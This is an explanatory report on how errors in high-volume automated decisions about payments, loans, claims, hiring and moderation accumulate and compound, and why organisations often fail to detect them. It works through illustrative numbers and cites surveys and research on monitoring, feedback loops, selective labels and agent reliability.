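# High-volume AI decisions: where errors compound and where organisations fail to see them

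## What is a high-volume AI decision, and how is one made?

A high-volume AI decision is one of many similar decisions about people or their money that software makes, or effectively settles, without a person reviewing each case. Such software blocks card payments, turns down loan applications, denies insurance claims, rejects job applicants, removes posts, suspends workers and routes calls between departments. A single decision can matter a great deal to the person it affects but usually matters little to the organisation, which may make millions of them in a month.

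The definition includes the words "effectively settles" so that it also covers the many organisations where the software only recommends and an employee clicks to confirm. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), treats such a process as equivalent to an automated one if the employee accepts the output mainly because it came from the system. One of its examples is Durham Constabulary, a British police force that in 2017 deployed a tool to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. Where staff rely this heavily on a recommendation, the EDPS advises organisations to presume that the decision is automated and to supervise it accordingly.

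Partial automation counts as well. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a guide from the Australian research body Gradient Institute, includes systems that automate only an intermediate step. For example, ranking a job applicant 900th out of 1,000 is not formally a rejection, but few recruiters read that far down the list.

### One loan application, from data to appeal

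Most of these systems have the same basic structure, illustrated here with a bank loan. Caetano and colleagues use a bank as their example, but the numbers below are invented.

Before the applicant applies, developers run a learning algorithm over the bank's records of past customers' card transactions and credit histories. Some of these customers repaid their loans and some did not, and the algorithm finds which patterns of transactions go with repayment. It outputs a model, a second piece of software that takes one person's records and returns a number.

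Suppose someone applies online for a small loan. The model uses her records to produce a score of 0.84, an estimated 84% probability that she will repay. The bank turns scores into decisions using thresholds, the cut-offs above or below which an action follows. In this example, it approves everyone at 0.90 or above and refuses everyone below 0.80. Managers choose these thresholds by weighing the cost of a bad loan against the cost of a lost customer, and they can change them at any time without changing the model.

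For most applicants, the bank immediately sends the money or a refusal. Our applicant falls between the two cut-offs, so her case joins a queue of exceptions for an underwriter to review. The width of that middle band depends a good deal on how many underwriters the bank employs. Somebody also has to build such a queue. The EDPS warns against assuming that a system will hand over odd cases by itself, since even software that registers high uncertainty may have no mechanism for passing a case to a person. It gives the example of a welfare system that finds income records conflicting with what a claimant declared. A well-designed system would stop and alert an official, but one without that provision will produce an answer anyway.

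The last stage is appeal. A refused applicant can complain or ask the bank to reconsider, and a person may then look at the file for the first time. Unlike the other stages, this one starts only if the customer acts. She must know that a decision was made, suspect that it was wrong and think an appeal is worth the effort.

The pipeline replaces a chain of people. In the older arrangement, as Caetano and colleagues describe it, a board sets strategy, managers turn the strategy into rules, and front-line staff apply the rules, using their discretion where the rules are unclear or don't cover a case. In the automated version, managers give developers an objective, and the software derives the detailed rules from data and applies them without discretion. A branch employee who noticed that an applicant's income had dipped because of parental leave could once have allowed for it. The model allows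 for it only if the data and the objective happen to include it.

Caetano and colleagues point to ample evidence that human decisions are biased and inconsistent, and an organisation that never measures them knows just as little about their quality. But a hundred loan officers make somewhat different mistakes, whereas one model with one threshold makes correlated errors, repeating the same mistake for every similar applicant.

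### Rules, learned models and agents

The software in the middle of the pipeline does not have to be artificial intelligence in any modern sense. The simplest kind applies a fixed rule written by a person, such as holding any payment above a certain sum to a new recipient. Similarly, data-matching software compares two sets of records, such as the income a person declared to a benefits office and the income an employer reported to the tax office, and flags every discrepancy. Data matching may produce no score, or the score may just be the size of the discrepancy.

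A learned model, like the bank's, gets its rules from past cases. It can combine hundreds of details that no rule-writer would have thought of, so it often predicts better than fixed rules do. But its rules may be unreadable even to the managers who asked for the model, whereas an auditor can read a fixed rule and object to it.

Agents are the newest kind of decision system. A language model is software trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. An agent is a program that lets such a model take several steps in a row and operate other software. For example, it might open an account record, check a refund policy and issue the refund. An agent may have no explicit threshold for managers to adjust. Managers instead guide its decisions with instructions in ordinary language, which are harder to test than a number.

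Several of the best documented failures of automated decision-making involve simple rules and formulas. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school-leavers' grades based on each school's past results. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, the EDPS reports, and students from disadvantaged backgrounds suffered disproportionately. An external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. None of this required machine learning, so a definition limited to "AI" would exclude such cases, which are some of the most instructive evidence. They belong with cases involving learned models because in both, a single system decides the outcome for a very large number of people, and nobody reviews each decision before it takes effect.

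Agents, by contrast, have spread quickly but so far decide few consequential cases, at least in British finance. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how UK financial firms treat their customers, published a survey of firms in October 2026. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that, of the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out, and only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, adds that fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments.

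That caution may not last. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes discussions with banks and insurers in late 2025, where participants said that agents challenge the idea of a "human in the loop". Several wanted risk management to rely more on testing and on monitoring the outcomes of whole systems.

### False alarms, misses and the base rate

Every system of this kind makes two sorts of error. A false positive is a case wrongly flagged, such as an honest payment that the bank blocks, and a false negative is a case wrongly let through, such as a fraudulent payment that the bank approves. How many of each an organisation gets depends on the quality of its model and where it sets the threshold. It also depends, often more than people expect, on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that should be flagged.

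Take 1,000,000 payments, of which 0.1% are fraudulent. A system catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments. That sounds like a good system, and the counts come out like this:

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Let through | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,890 flagged payments, 900 are fraudulent. The system's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is therefore about 8%. It stops about eleven honest payments for every fraudulent one it catches.

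The reason is that honest payments outnumber fraudulent ones by 999 to 1, so that a small percentage of the honest ones is still a much larger number than nearly all of the fraudulent ones. In general terms, with *b* for the base rate, *c* for the share of fraud caught and *f* for the share of honest payments wrongly flagged:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b \times c}{b \times c + (1-b) \times f}$$

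If fraud were ten times as common, at 1% of payments, the same system would have a precision of about 48%. A vendor's precision figure therefore means little until the buyer knows the base rate in the test data, and a system that worked well on a batch of suspicious cases can do badly on ordinary traffic.

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a system gets right, is an even worse guide. The system above gets 98.99% of payments right, but a system that flagged nothing would get 99.9% right and catch no fraud.

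The bank can increase precision by raising the threshold. Suppose that at a higher threshold the system catches only 60% of the fraud but wrongly flags just 0.1% of honest payments. It then flags 1,599 payments, 600 of them fraudulent, so precision rises to about 38%, but missed frauds also rise, from 100 to 400. Only a better model or better data can reduce both types of error. With a given model, moving the threshold reduces one type but increases the other, which changes who is harmed.

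Whether 8% is acceptable depends on what happens after a payment is flagged. Eleven false alarms for each fraud may be reasonable if the customer can confirm the payment with one tap after a text message, but they are hard to defend if the bank freezes the account that holds the customer's rent. The example is also easier than real cases because it assumes that somebody knows which of the million payments were fraudulent.

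### Why firms give up reviewing each case

If an organisation makes 1,000,000 decisions a month and a person spends five minutes on each, the work takes 5,000,000 minutes, or about 83,000 hours. At 160 working hours a month, that requires about 520 full-time staff who do nothing else, without allowing for holidays or training. Some decisions also have to be made within seconds, such as when a shopper is waiting at a till.

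Reviewing only the flagged payments takes far less work. At five minutes each, the 10,890 flagged payments take about 900 hours, the work of roughly six people. The smaller workload gives firms a reason to choose this arrangement, and it is sensible as far as it goes. Six attentive people could release many of the 9,990 honest payments that were flagged. But they would never see the 100 frauds among the 989,110 unflagged payments, about one in every 9,900, because nobody opens those payments.

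A manager can also cut the cost of review by spending less time on each case. At thirty seconds a case, reviewing all million decisions takes only 52 people, and the organisation can truthfully say that a human looks at every one. But thirty seconds may not be enough to change an outcome. Review is nominal when reviewers lack the time, information or authority to change outcomes.

### Where organisations use these systems

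Most of the evidence on high-volume AI decisions comes from seven areas, which differ in what happens after a decision and in who is harmed when it is wrong.

| Domain | The decision | What follows automatically | Who bears a wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud checks | Whether a payment or account looks fraudulent | The payment fails or the account freezes | The honest customer; after a missed fraud, the victim or the bank |
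| Lending and insurance underwriting | Whether to offer credit or cover, and at what price | An offer, a refusal or a higher price | The applicant who would have repaid or who pays too much; the firm that accepts a bad risk |
| Insurance claims | Whether to pay a claim, and how much | A payment, a denial or a request for more documents | The patient or policyholder who must cover the bill; the insurer that pays a false claim |
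| Hiring | Which applicants go forward | A rejection, or a low place in a ranking | The qualified applicant; the employer who never meets them |
| Content moderation | Whether a post breaks the platform's rules | Removal, reduced reach or a suspended account | The author of a permitted post; the people whom a missed post harms |
| Performance management | How well a worker is doing, and whether to reward or sanction | Fewer shifts, a warning or a suspension | The worker who loses income; colleagues and customers when real misconduct goes unnoticed |
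| Customer routing | Which queue, department or automated reply a customer gets | A wait, a transfer or a standard answer | The customer with an urgent problem; the firm that loses the customer |

False positives mostly harm people outside the organisation or workers with little power inside it, while false negatives more often cost the organisation itself money, which its accountants record.

Many financial firms use or are testing such systems. For *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 628 organisations, including 352 financial firms. Of the financial firms that responded, 57% used AI for fraud detection, 54% for modelling credit risk and 74% for customer support. These figures include pilots, so they overstate how many firms use AI for all their customers.

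The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* draws on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% of firms had at least one software tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. This definition is very broad and includes work-scheduling software, much of which involves no AI. A narrower item in the survey is more relevant here: across all six countries, 14% of firms had tools to sanction poor performance and 23% had tools to reward good performance. Desmarais (2025), in *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI*, reports a much lower overall figure for Europe than the OECD's 79%, probably mainly because the two surveys counted different things.

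All of these numbers count firms, which is a poor way to measure decisions. Counting systems has the same weakness. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), firms reported that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making and only 2% were fully autonomous. One fully autonomous payment filter can make more decisions in a day than a hundred advisory tools make in a year, so 2% of uses could be a much larger share of decisions. The 2% also leaves out every system whose recommendations an employee confirms without really looking.

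## Why do errors compound when decisions are made at volume?

Some errors in high-volume systems simply accumulate, because the software repeats the same mistake until somebody stops it. Others compound in the strict sense, because one wrong decision makes further wrong decisions more likely. Earlier detection works well against repeated mistakes, but less well once a mistake has changed the data the system learns from or other organisations have copied it.

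### Repetition until somebody notices

The number of wrong decisions of a given kind is the product of three quantities:

$$\text{wrong decisions} = \text{daily volume} \times \text{error rate} \times \text{detection lag}$$

The detection lag is the time between the first wrong decision of a given kind and the organisation noticing the error. Suppose a system makes 50,000 decisions a day, gets 0.5% of them wrong and runs for 90 days before anyone notices. It makes 50,000 × 0.005 × 90 = 22,500 wrong decisions. A loan officer with the same error rate who decides 20 cases a day makes nine over the same 90 days.

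Because the quantities multiply, halving the lag prevents as many wrong decisions as halving the error rate. The lag tends to be longest where the error rate is low. If a fault blocks every payment, customers complain at once, and an engineer who fixes it within ten minutes limits the damage to about 350 payments. A fault that affects one payment in 200 can go on for months, so it may do far more harm in total.

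### Errors that arrive together

An error rate is an average, and a manager who knows the average may still be badly surprised by a particular month. How badly depends on whether the errors are correlated. If a system makes *n* decisions and each has a probability *p* of being wrong, the expected number of errors is *np*. The variance, which measures how far the actual number tends to stray from the expected one, is

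$$\text{variance} = np(1-p)\,[1 + (n-1)\rho]$$

The symbol ρ (rho) is the average correlation between errors in any two decisions. It is 0 if an error in one decision reveals nothing about the others, and 1 if all the decisions are right or wrong together. The part before the square bracket is the variance for independent errors. The bracket adds the effect of pairs of decisions going wrong together. Each decision can be paired with *n* − 1 others, so even a tiny ρ can greatly increase the variance when *n* is large.

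A batch of 10,000 decisions, each with a 2% chance of error, has an expected 200 errors, however correlated the errors are. If errors are independent, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 14, and nearly every batch contains between 160 and 240 errors. If the correlation between errors (ρ) is 0.01, the standard deviation is about 141.

Even a correlation of 0.01 between errors in the same batch can mean that one batch in ten has about four times as many errors as the others. The error rate might be about 1.5% in nine batches and about 6.2% in the tenth, perhaps because a data supplier has changed a format. With 10,000 decisions per batch, a manager used to seeing around 153 errors would then see 620.

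Higher volume doesn't reduce this variation relative to the expected number of errors when errors are correlated. With independent errors, the standard deviation falls from 7% of the expected number at 10,000 decisions (14 against 200) to 0.7% at a million (140 against 20,000). With ρ at 0.01, it stays at about 70% however many decisions the system makes.

Buying a second system may help less than a firm expects. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews research showing that equally accurate models can disagree about the same person. But developers who adopt popular methods without checking whether they suit the task tend to build models that behave alike. This contributes to algorithmic monoculture, where many organisations rely on the same or similar models.

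*The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026) applies the same variance formula to a firm whose employees increasingly defer to AI. It is a student essay entered for a University of Cambridge risk prize, though Cambridge Judge Business School's *Winners of the Cambridge-McKinsey Risk Prize* lists another entry in first place for 2026. Its results come from a simulation, not from measurements of real firms. In the simulated firm of 200 employees, average errors fall by 38% while the worst-case quarterly loss rises by 56%. This pattern is plausible, but the sizes depend heavily on the assumptions. One assumption is that in 8% of quarters, the AI becomes less reliable just as an outside shock hits the firm. Hatmi rightly calls the exercise "a stress test, not a forecast".

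### Predictions that change what they predict

Unlike in the cases so far, a wrong decision can also affect the next one. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies such cases. It calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default and charges her a high interest rate, which makes it harder for her to repay.

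Suppose 10% of a group of borrowers would default at the bank's ordinary interest rate. For each percentage point of default risk the model predicts, the bank raises the interest rate enough to push another 0.5% of the group into default. The bank retrains the model every year on the latest results.

In the first year the model predicts that 10% will default, the bank prices accordingly, and 15% default. In the second year the model therefore predicts 15%, the bank raises prices, and 17.5% default. The default rate rises to 18.75% in the third year and about 19.4% in the fourth, and eventually both the prediction and the default rate settle at 20%. A bank that compares forecasts with outcomes will then conclude that its model is excellent, although its own prices cause half of the defaults.

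Perdomo and colleagues call such a resting place performatively stable. They prove that repeated retraining reaches one if the error measure meets certain mathematical conditions and small changes in the model cause sufficiently small changes in the population. Otherwise retraining may never settle. In the bank example, if each point of predicted risk raised defaults by more than one point, predictions would climb every year until nearly everyone defaulted.

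Choosing the model with the smallest prediction error doesn't solve the problem either. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose odds shift in response to the forecast. With one choice of numbers for their formula, the coin lands on its favoured side 60% of the time without a forecast's influence. Retraining settles on a forecast of about 63%, which is correct once the forecast has had its effect. The model with the lowest average error forecasts 70%, but the coin then lands on that side only 65% of the time. Its error is lowest because its exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided, and a lopsided coin is easier to predict. By the same logic, a lender that judges models only on accuracy could choose one that makes its borrowers' problems worse.

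### Checks that produce their own evidence

Feedback can also distort what an organisation knows without changing anyone's behaviour. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses software that sends police patrols to the areas with the most recorded crime. Patrols record the crimes they come across, so the software sends more patrols to the same areas. In the simplest version of the paper's model, with crime rates of 10% in one area and 11% in another, the software eventually sends every patrol to the second area.

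The same thing can happen to a fraud team. Suppose the team can check 1,000 accounts a month, and software divides the checks between two regions in proportion to the fraud found in each region the month before. The true fraud rate is 10% in the north and 11% in the south, and the team starts with an even split.

| Month | Checks, north | Checks, south | Fraud found, north | Fraud found, south |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
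| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| 10 | 298 | 702 | 30 | 77 |
| 25 | 92 | 908 | 9 | 100 |
| 50 | 9 | 991 | 1 | 109 |

In month 2, the split matches the true rates by chance, but nothing in the process keeps it there. By month 25, the team finds about eleven times as much fraud in the south as in the north, and a manager who looked only at those totals would think the south had a serious problem. The drift is unusually fast because the software uses only the past month's records, and a long history would slow it.

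Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations with estimates of drug use in two areas of Oakland, California. The area with more drug use should have received 56.7% of patrols, but it ended up with all of them. Crimes that residents report don't depend on where the patrols are, and including them reduced the error in the split but didn't eliminate it. The simulations assume that both patrols and residents record crime at its true rate, and real records are probably less accurate.

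Their remedy is to count a smaller share of the incidents that patrols discover in areas they visit more often. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the software discards 90% of the incidents they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other area. With this change, the simulated patrols moved towards the correct split. The fraud team could more simply compare fraud per check, which stays at 10% and 11%. But by month 50 it makes only nine checks in the north, too few to estimate a rate, so it also needs to keep checking places where it expects to find little. Lenders and employers have a harder problem, known as selective labels, because they never see how the people they turned away would have done.

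### Flags that outlive their correction

Errors can also spread from one system to another. Suppose a bank wrongly flags a customer as a suspected fraudster and shares the flag with a database that other lenders consult. A second lender copies the flag into its own records. A third refuses her a credit card, and a fourth sees the refusal and lowers her score.

When the first bank withdraws the mistaken mark, it changes one record. The others change only if somebody sends the correction and the receiving system matches it to the right person and overwrites what it stored. If each of ten copies independently has a 90% chance of being corrected, the chance that all ten are corrected is only about 35%.

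Some copies of the mark are no longer recognisable as copies, because the mark has become a refusal in one place, a lower score in another, and perhaps a "fraud" example in the training data for a future model. Deleting the original mark doesn't reverse any of these. A fifth lender that sees a mark, a refusal and a low score could reasonably count them as three separate warnings, although all three come from one mistake. No single organisation holds all the copies, so none can easily count how often this happens.

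### Long chains of steps

Even within one organisation, a decision may depend on a long series of steps. To settle an insurance claim, software might read a form, identify the customer, find the policy, look up a price and so on. If there are twenty steps, each 99% reliable and failing independently, the chance that all succeed is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. At 50,000 cases a day, roughly 9,100 would have at least one failed step.

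Assuming that errors are independent is fairly pessimistic here. If the same difficult cases tend to fail at every step, more cases get through without any error, up to 99% if the failures always fall on the same cases. Checks that catch and fix half of the failures at each step also raise the overall success rate, to about 90%.

Agents have made this old calculation newly important. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation round and ask how long a task an agent can complete. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, never corrects itself and must succeed overall with probability *s*, the longest task it can manage is about

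$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. For an even chance of success, 99% accuracy per step gives 69 steps and 99.9% gives 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would look trivial on a test of single steps, makes the feasible task ten times as long.

They then tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best performer in this experiment made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. To find out why, the researchers planted wrong totals in the conversation history. The more errors the history contained, the more often the models made new ones, and larger models had the same weakness. The accuracy of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, stayed stable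 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This form of compounding may therefore be less of a worry with current reasoning models, though adding up numbers is much simpler than handling a claim.

Evidence from more realistic tasks is harder to interpret. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the research organisation METR, compares agents by the length of the tasks they complete with 50% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take humans. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute's worth of work. If so, the tasks it can complete with 80% reliability should be about a third as long as those it can complete with 50% reliability. METR's estimate is lower, at a quarter to a sixth as long.

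Toby Ord, who proposed the half-life, has since concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that METR's curves can't establish this. Tasks that take a person the same amount of time may differ greatly in difficulty for an agent, and a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the failure rate within each task is constant or rising.

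Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's observation that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the agent either always succeeded or always failed. They would expect about 60% if the runs were independent. An agent that mishandles one kind of case will therefore probably mishandle it again, so a firm that runs the agent twice and compares the answers will catch fewer errors than it might hope. Zhao's single-author preprint also analyses whether failure rates rise within a task, but that analysis rests on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data.

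In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose. Their measures of reliability include whether an agent still handles a request correctly when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", and whether it gets the same result when it repeats a task. On the second measure, an agent that always fails a task scores as well as one that always succeeds. That makes sense for engineers, who find predictable failures easier to deal with, but an organisation that buys a consistent agent still needs to find out which tasks it gets wrong.

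### The case for one consistent system

None of this shows that organisations should go back to human decisions. If the staff the software replaced had an error rate of 2%, they would have made 90,000 wrong decisions over the same 90 days, compared with the software's 22,500, but often nobody knows what the staff's error rate was.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that software also makes discrimination easier to investigate. A manager accused of discriminating against a job applicant may lie about the reasons for a decision or may not know them. With software, an investigator can change one detail of the application, run it again and see whether the decision changes. The investigator can also examine the training data and the objective that the developers chose. Kleinberg and colleagues cite a study of decisions in New York about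 which defendants to jail before trial. It found that ranking defendants by predicted risk could in principle reduce the number jailed by 42% without increasing crime, which suggests that judges were making many errors.

Testing matters more if repair is easy. Mullainathan (2019), in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, contrasts two studies of racial bias, one among employers and one in health care software. Changing how thousands of managers judge applicants is slow, and training against unconscious bias seems to have a modest effect at best. In the health care case, both the researchers and the software's manufacturer built prototypes that would fix the bias (Deccan Herald version).

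This is a strong argument, because the same uniformity that makes errors repeat means that one corrected rule can stop a mistake in every future case. But the correction does not compensate the 22,500 people already affected or withdraw the flags that other firms have copied. A faulty correction would also apply to every future case.

The argument depends on organisations keeping records of their algorithms and on someone examining them. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require organisations to keep the training data and other components of an algorithm, and they warn that without such safeguards discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. In the health care case, researchers found the bias by studying the software. Mullainathan says the manufacturer had not intended any.

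## Why does an organisation fail to see its own errors?

Most organisations that automate decisions monitor the software to some extent, but they tend to record what is easy to measure, such as response times, the number of cases decided and the share refused. These measurements do not show whether a decision was right. A blind spot is a kind of error that routine measurements cannot show, and six blind spots account for much of what organisations miss.

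### What organisations check after deployment

*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 people who work with machine-learning systems, and 23% of them did not monitor their systems once they were in use. The rest mostly monitored model performance, response times, server load and drift (a change in the incoming data since the model was trained), but far fewer monitored fairness.

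About a quarter of the survey respondents who monitored their systems had never met a problem in production, compared with about half of those who didn't monitor. People who don't look for problems find fewer of them, though perhaps people with trouble-free systems also see no need to monitor. The comparison is rough because only about 20 respondents didn't monitor, and the researchers recruited participants through social media and a paid panel. About 40% of respondents needed three days or more to find and fix a problem, and that figure excludes problems nobody found.

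*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic papers, tool websites and other sources. These most often covered operational performance (such as speed and cost), safety, and shifts in a model's inputs or outputs. Only two covered concept drift, a change in how the inputs relate to the true outcome. It would matter a lot to a lender if a steady job no longer predicted repayment as well as it once did, but confirming this takes data on who repaid. Software can detect a shift in a model's outputs without data on outcomes. No source covered an entire system, from the incoming data to the effects on people. Of the 78 sources that presented a method or tool, only nine tested it in live use.

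Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, used survey data from 2,562 hospitals. Among those with predictive models in 2024, 70.7% said they had checked all or most of them for accuracy and 56.9% for bias, while 58.1% said they evaluated or monitored models after introducing them. A hospital that ran one superficial check could answer yes.

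### Outcomes that nobody observes

Lenders and employers see outcomes only for the cases their systems let through, a problem known as selective labels. Lakkaraju and colleagues described it in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail decisions as an example. A court can observe whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases him, so the recorded outcomes depend on the judges' choices and are not a random sample of defendants. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that medical researchers had encountered a closely related problem by 1983. They called it verification bias, because doctors give the definitive test only to selected patients.

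Imagine a lender that receives 10,000 applications and approves 6,000, of which 5,700 end in repayment. On the cases it can check, the lender is right 95% of the time. Its records fit both of these scenarios equally well:

| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Approved and repaid (right) | 5,700 | 5,700 |
| Approved and defaulted (wrong) | 300 | 300 |
| Refused, would have defaulted (right) | 3,600 | 1,000 |
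| Refused, would have repaid (wrong) | 400 | 3,000 |
| Accuracy on approved cases | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy on all cases | 93% | 67% |

The lender never sees the two rows about refused applicants. Without further assumptions, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 57%, if everyone it refused would have repaid, to 97%, if none would have. Relying on the visible figure could also lead the lender to make the wrong change. A stricter threshold would probably raise the 95%, because the lender would approve only its safest applicants, but it would also turn away more people who would have repaid.

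An obvious repair, guessing the missing outcomes from approved applicants who look similar, goes wrong if the earlier decision-makers knew something that the database doesn't contain. Say 1,000 applicants have short credit histories, and loan officers approve only the 300 who bring a letter from a long-standing employer. Of these, 285 repay. Nobody records the letters, so a model trained on the results will predict that 95% of applicants with short histories repay. If only half of the other 700 would repay, a lender that approves all 1,000 because of this prediction will be repaid by 635 of them, not 950. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such hidden factors produces inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations.

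Statistical corrections help only when their assumptions hold, and many assume that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is rarely reasonable, because people whom experts always refuse never enter the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) allows for decision-makers who saw information missing from the records, but its method can then give only a range of possible answers.

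Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a method called contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. Researchers start with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released, since they know how those cases turned out. They use the model to choose the riskiest of these defendants for detention until its release rate matches that of a stricter judge. They then compare how many of the remaining defendants fail to return with how many of those released by the stricter judge do. The comparison is fair only if the judges receive similar cases. A firm that has replaced all its loan officers with one model and one threshold no longer has lenient and strict officers to compare.

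The lender that wrongly trusted short credit histories will find out when the loans default. If it instead refuses people who would have repaid, it has no repayment records to reveal the mistake, so the mistake can last as long as the model is in use.

### Averages over unlike groups

Even with complete outcome data, an overall error rate can hide a group for whom the system works badly. Suppose a system makes 1,000,000 decisions, 50,000 of them about people who recently moved to the country and have few records. It gets 20% of the newcomers' cases wrong and 1% of the rest. The overall error rate is 1.95%, which a manager might well accept, yet newcomers account for 10,000 of the 19,500 errors. If their error rate had just doubled from 10%, the overall rate would have risen by only half a percentage point. Similarly, an average across every employer that uses a vendor's hiring test, such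 as one sold by pymetrics, can hide particular jobs where the test screens out one group.

Breaking the results down by group is worthwhile, but somebody has to choose the groups. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, many with too few people to measure. An analyst who tests 200 groups and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm on each should expect about ten alarms even if nothing is wrong. False alarms already wear out the people who do this work, according to the survey by Naveed and colleagues. One respondent found it hard to ensure fairness across subgroups because the team lacked balanced data on true outcomes.

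A breakdown can also mislead if the recorded outcomes are biased. The fraud team that kept checking the south found more fraud there, so a model that flagged southern accounts more often would have looked accurate. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that observational data alone can't establish whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. Researchers may need a dedicated experiment to find out.

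### Complaints as a measure of error

Organisations that cannot observe the right answer often rely on complaints instead. In the same survey, 9% of respondents relied on user feedback to monitor their systems. Complaints reveal errors, sometimes very quickly, but they are a poor measure of how many there are.

Suppose an insurer issues 1,000,000 denials, people appeal 1% of them, and the insurer overturns 60% of the appealed denials. These figures don't establish the insurer's overall error rate. A manager could put it at 0.6% by counting only the 6,000 overturned denials as errors, and a critic could put it at 60% by assuming that the unappealed denials were wrong as often as the appealed ones.

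If *N* is the number of denials, *a* the share appealed and *r* the reversal rate (the share of appealed decisions that are overturned), and if the appeals themselves are decided correctly, then

$$N a r \;\le\; \text{wrong denials} \;\le\; N - N a (1 - r)$$

The number of wrong denials is at least 6,000, the number overturned on appeal, and at most 996,000, which is every denial except the 4,000 that the insurer upheld on appeal. Both extremes are implausible, but the appeal figures alone cannot narrow the range because they contain no information about the 990,000 denials that nobody contested.

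People who appeal differ from those who don't. They may have stronger cases, in which case 60% overstates the general error rate. They may also have more time, more money or a doctor willing to write letters, and people without these advantages may have been wrongly denied just as often. The number of appeals also depends on how hard it is to appeal. If the insurer adds a long form that halves appeals and the reversal rate stays the same, overturned denials fall from 6,000 to 3,000 even though no decision has improved.

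Some errors produce no complaints because the person affected benefits. A fraudster whose payment goes through has no reason to report it. To narrow the range of possible error rates, an insurer needs an audit in which people carefully re-decide a random sample of cases, including those nobody appealed.

### Targets that count the harm as success

An organisation may have the relevant number on its dashboard and misread it. If an insurer judges its claims software by the money saved, wrongly denying a $4,000 claim improves the result as much as rightly denying one. In a benefits office that counts closed cases, a claimant who gives up adds to the total.

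Customer service has the same problem with "contacts avoided", the share of customers who never reach an employee. Suppose 100,000 people use a company's chatbot, of whom 55,000 get what they need, 15,000 give up and 30,000 reach an employee. If the company then hides its telephone number and another 10,000 give up, contacts avoided rise from 70% to 80%. The team responsible may well receive a bonus, even though no more customers got what they needed.

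Caetano and colleagues trace part of the problem to managers who are used to directing people and may not state objectives as precisely as software requires. Employees told to close cases quickly usually know without being told that they should also solve the customer's problem.

Larger companies typically use three lines of defence to catch such mistakes. The business unit manages its own risks, a separate compliance team checks that it follows the rules, and internal auditors report to the board. Caetano and colleagues point out that auditors are used to asking employees why they made a decision, which is harder with a system that keeps no record of its reasons. Risk and compliance practitioners also told them that many organisations tacitly reward people for under-reporting risk. That evidence comes from conversations, so it doesn't show how common the practice is. If all three lines judge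 the claims software by the same savings figure, their independence will hardly help them catch its errors.

### A vendor with the model and a client with the outcomes

When an organisation buys its decision software, as many do, the information needed to find errors is split between vendor and client. The vendor knows what data it used to train the model and what changed in the latest version, but the client knows who complained, who repaid and which patients became ill. If the vendor releases an update in March and the client's refusals rise in April, the client may blame the season, while the vendor sees only that the new version did better in the vendor's tests.

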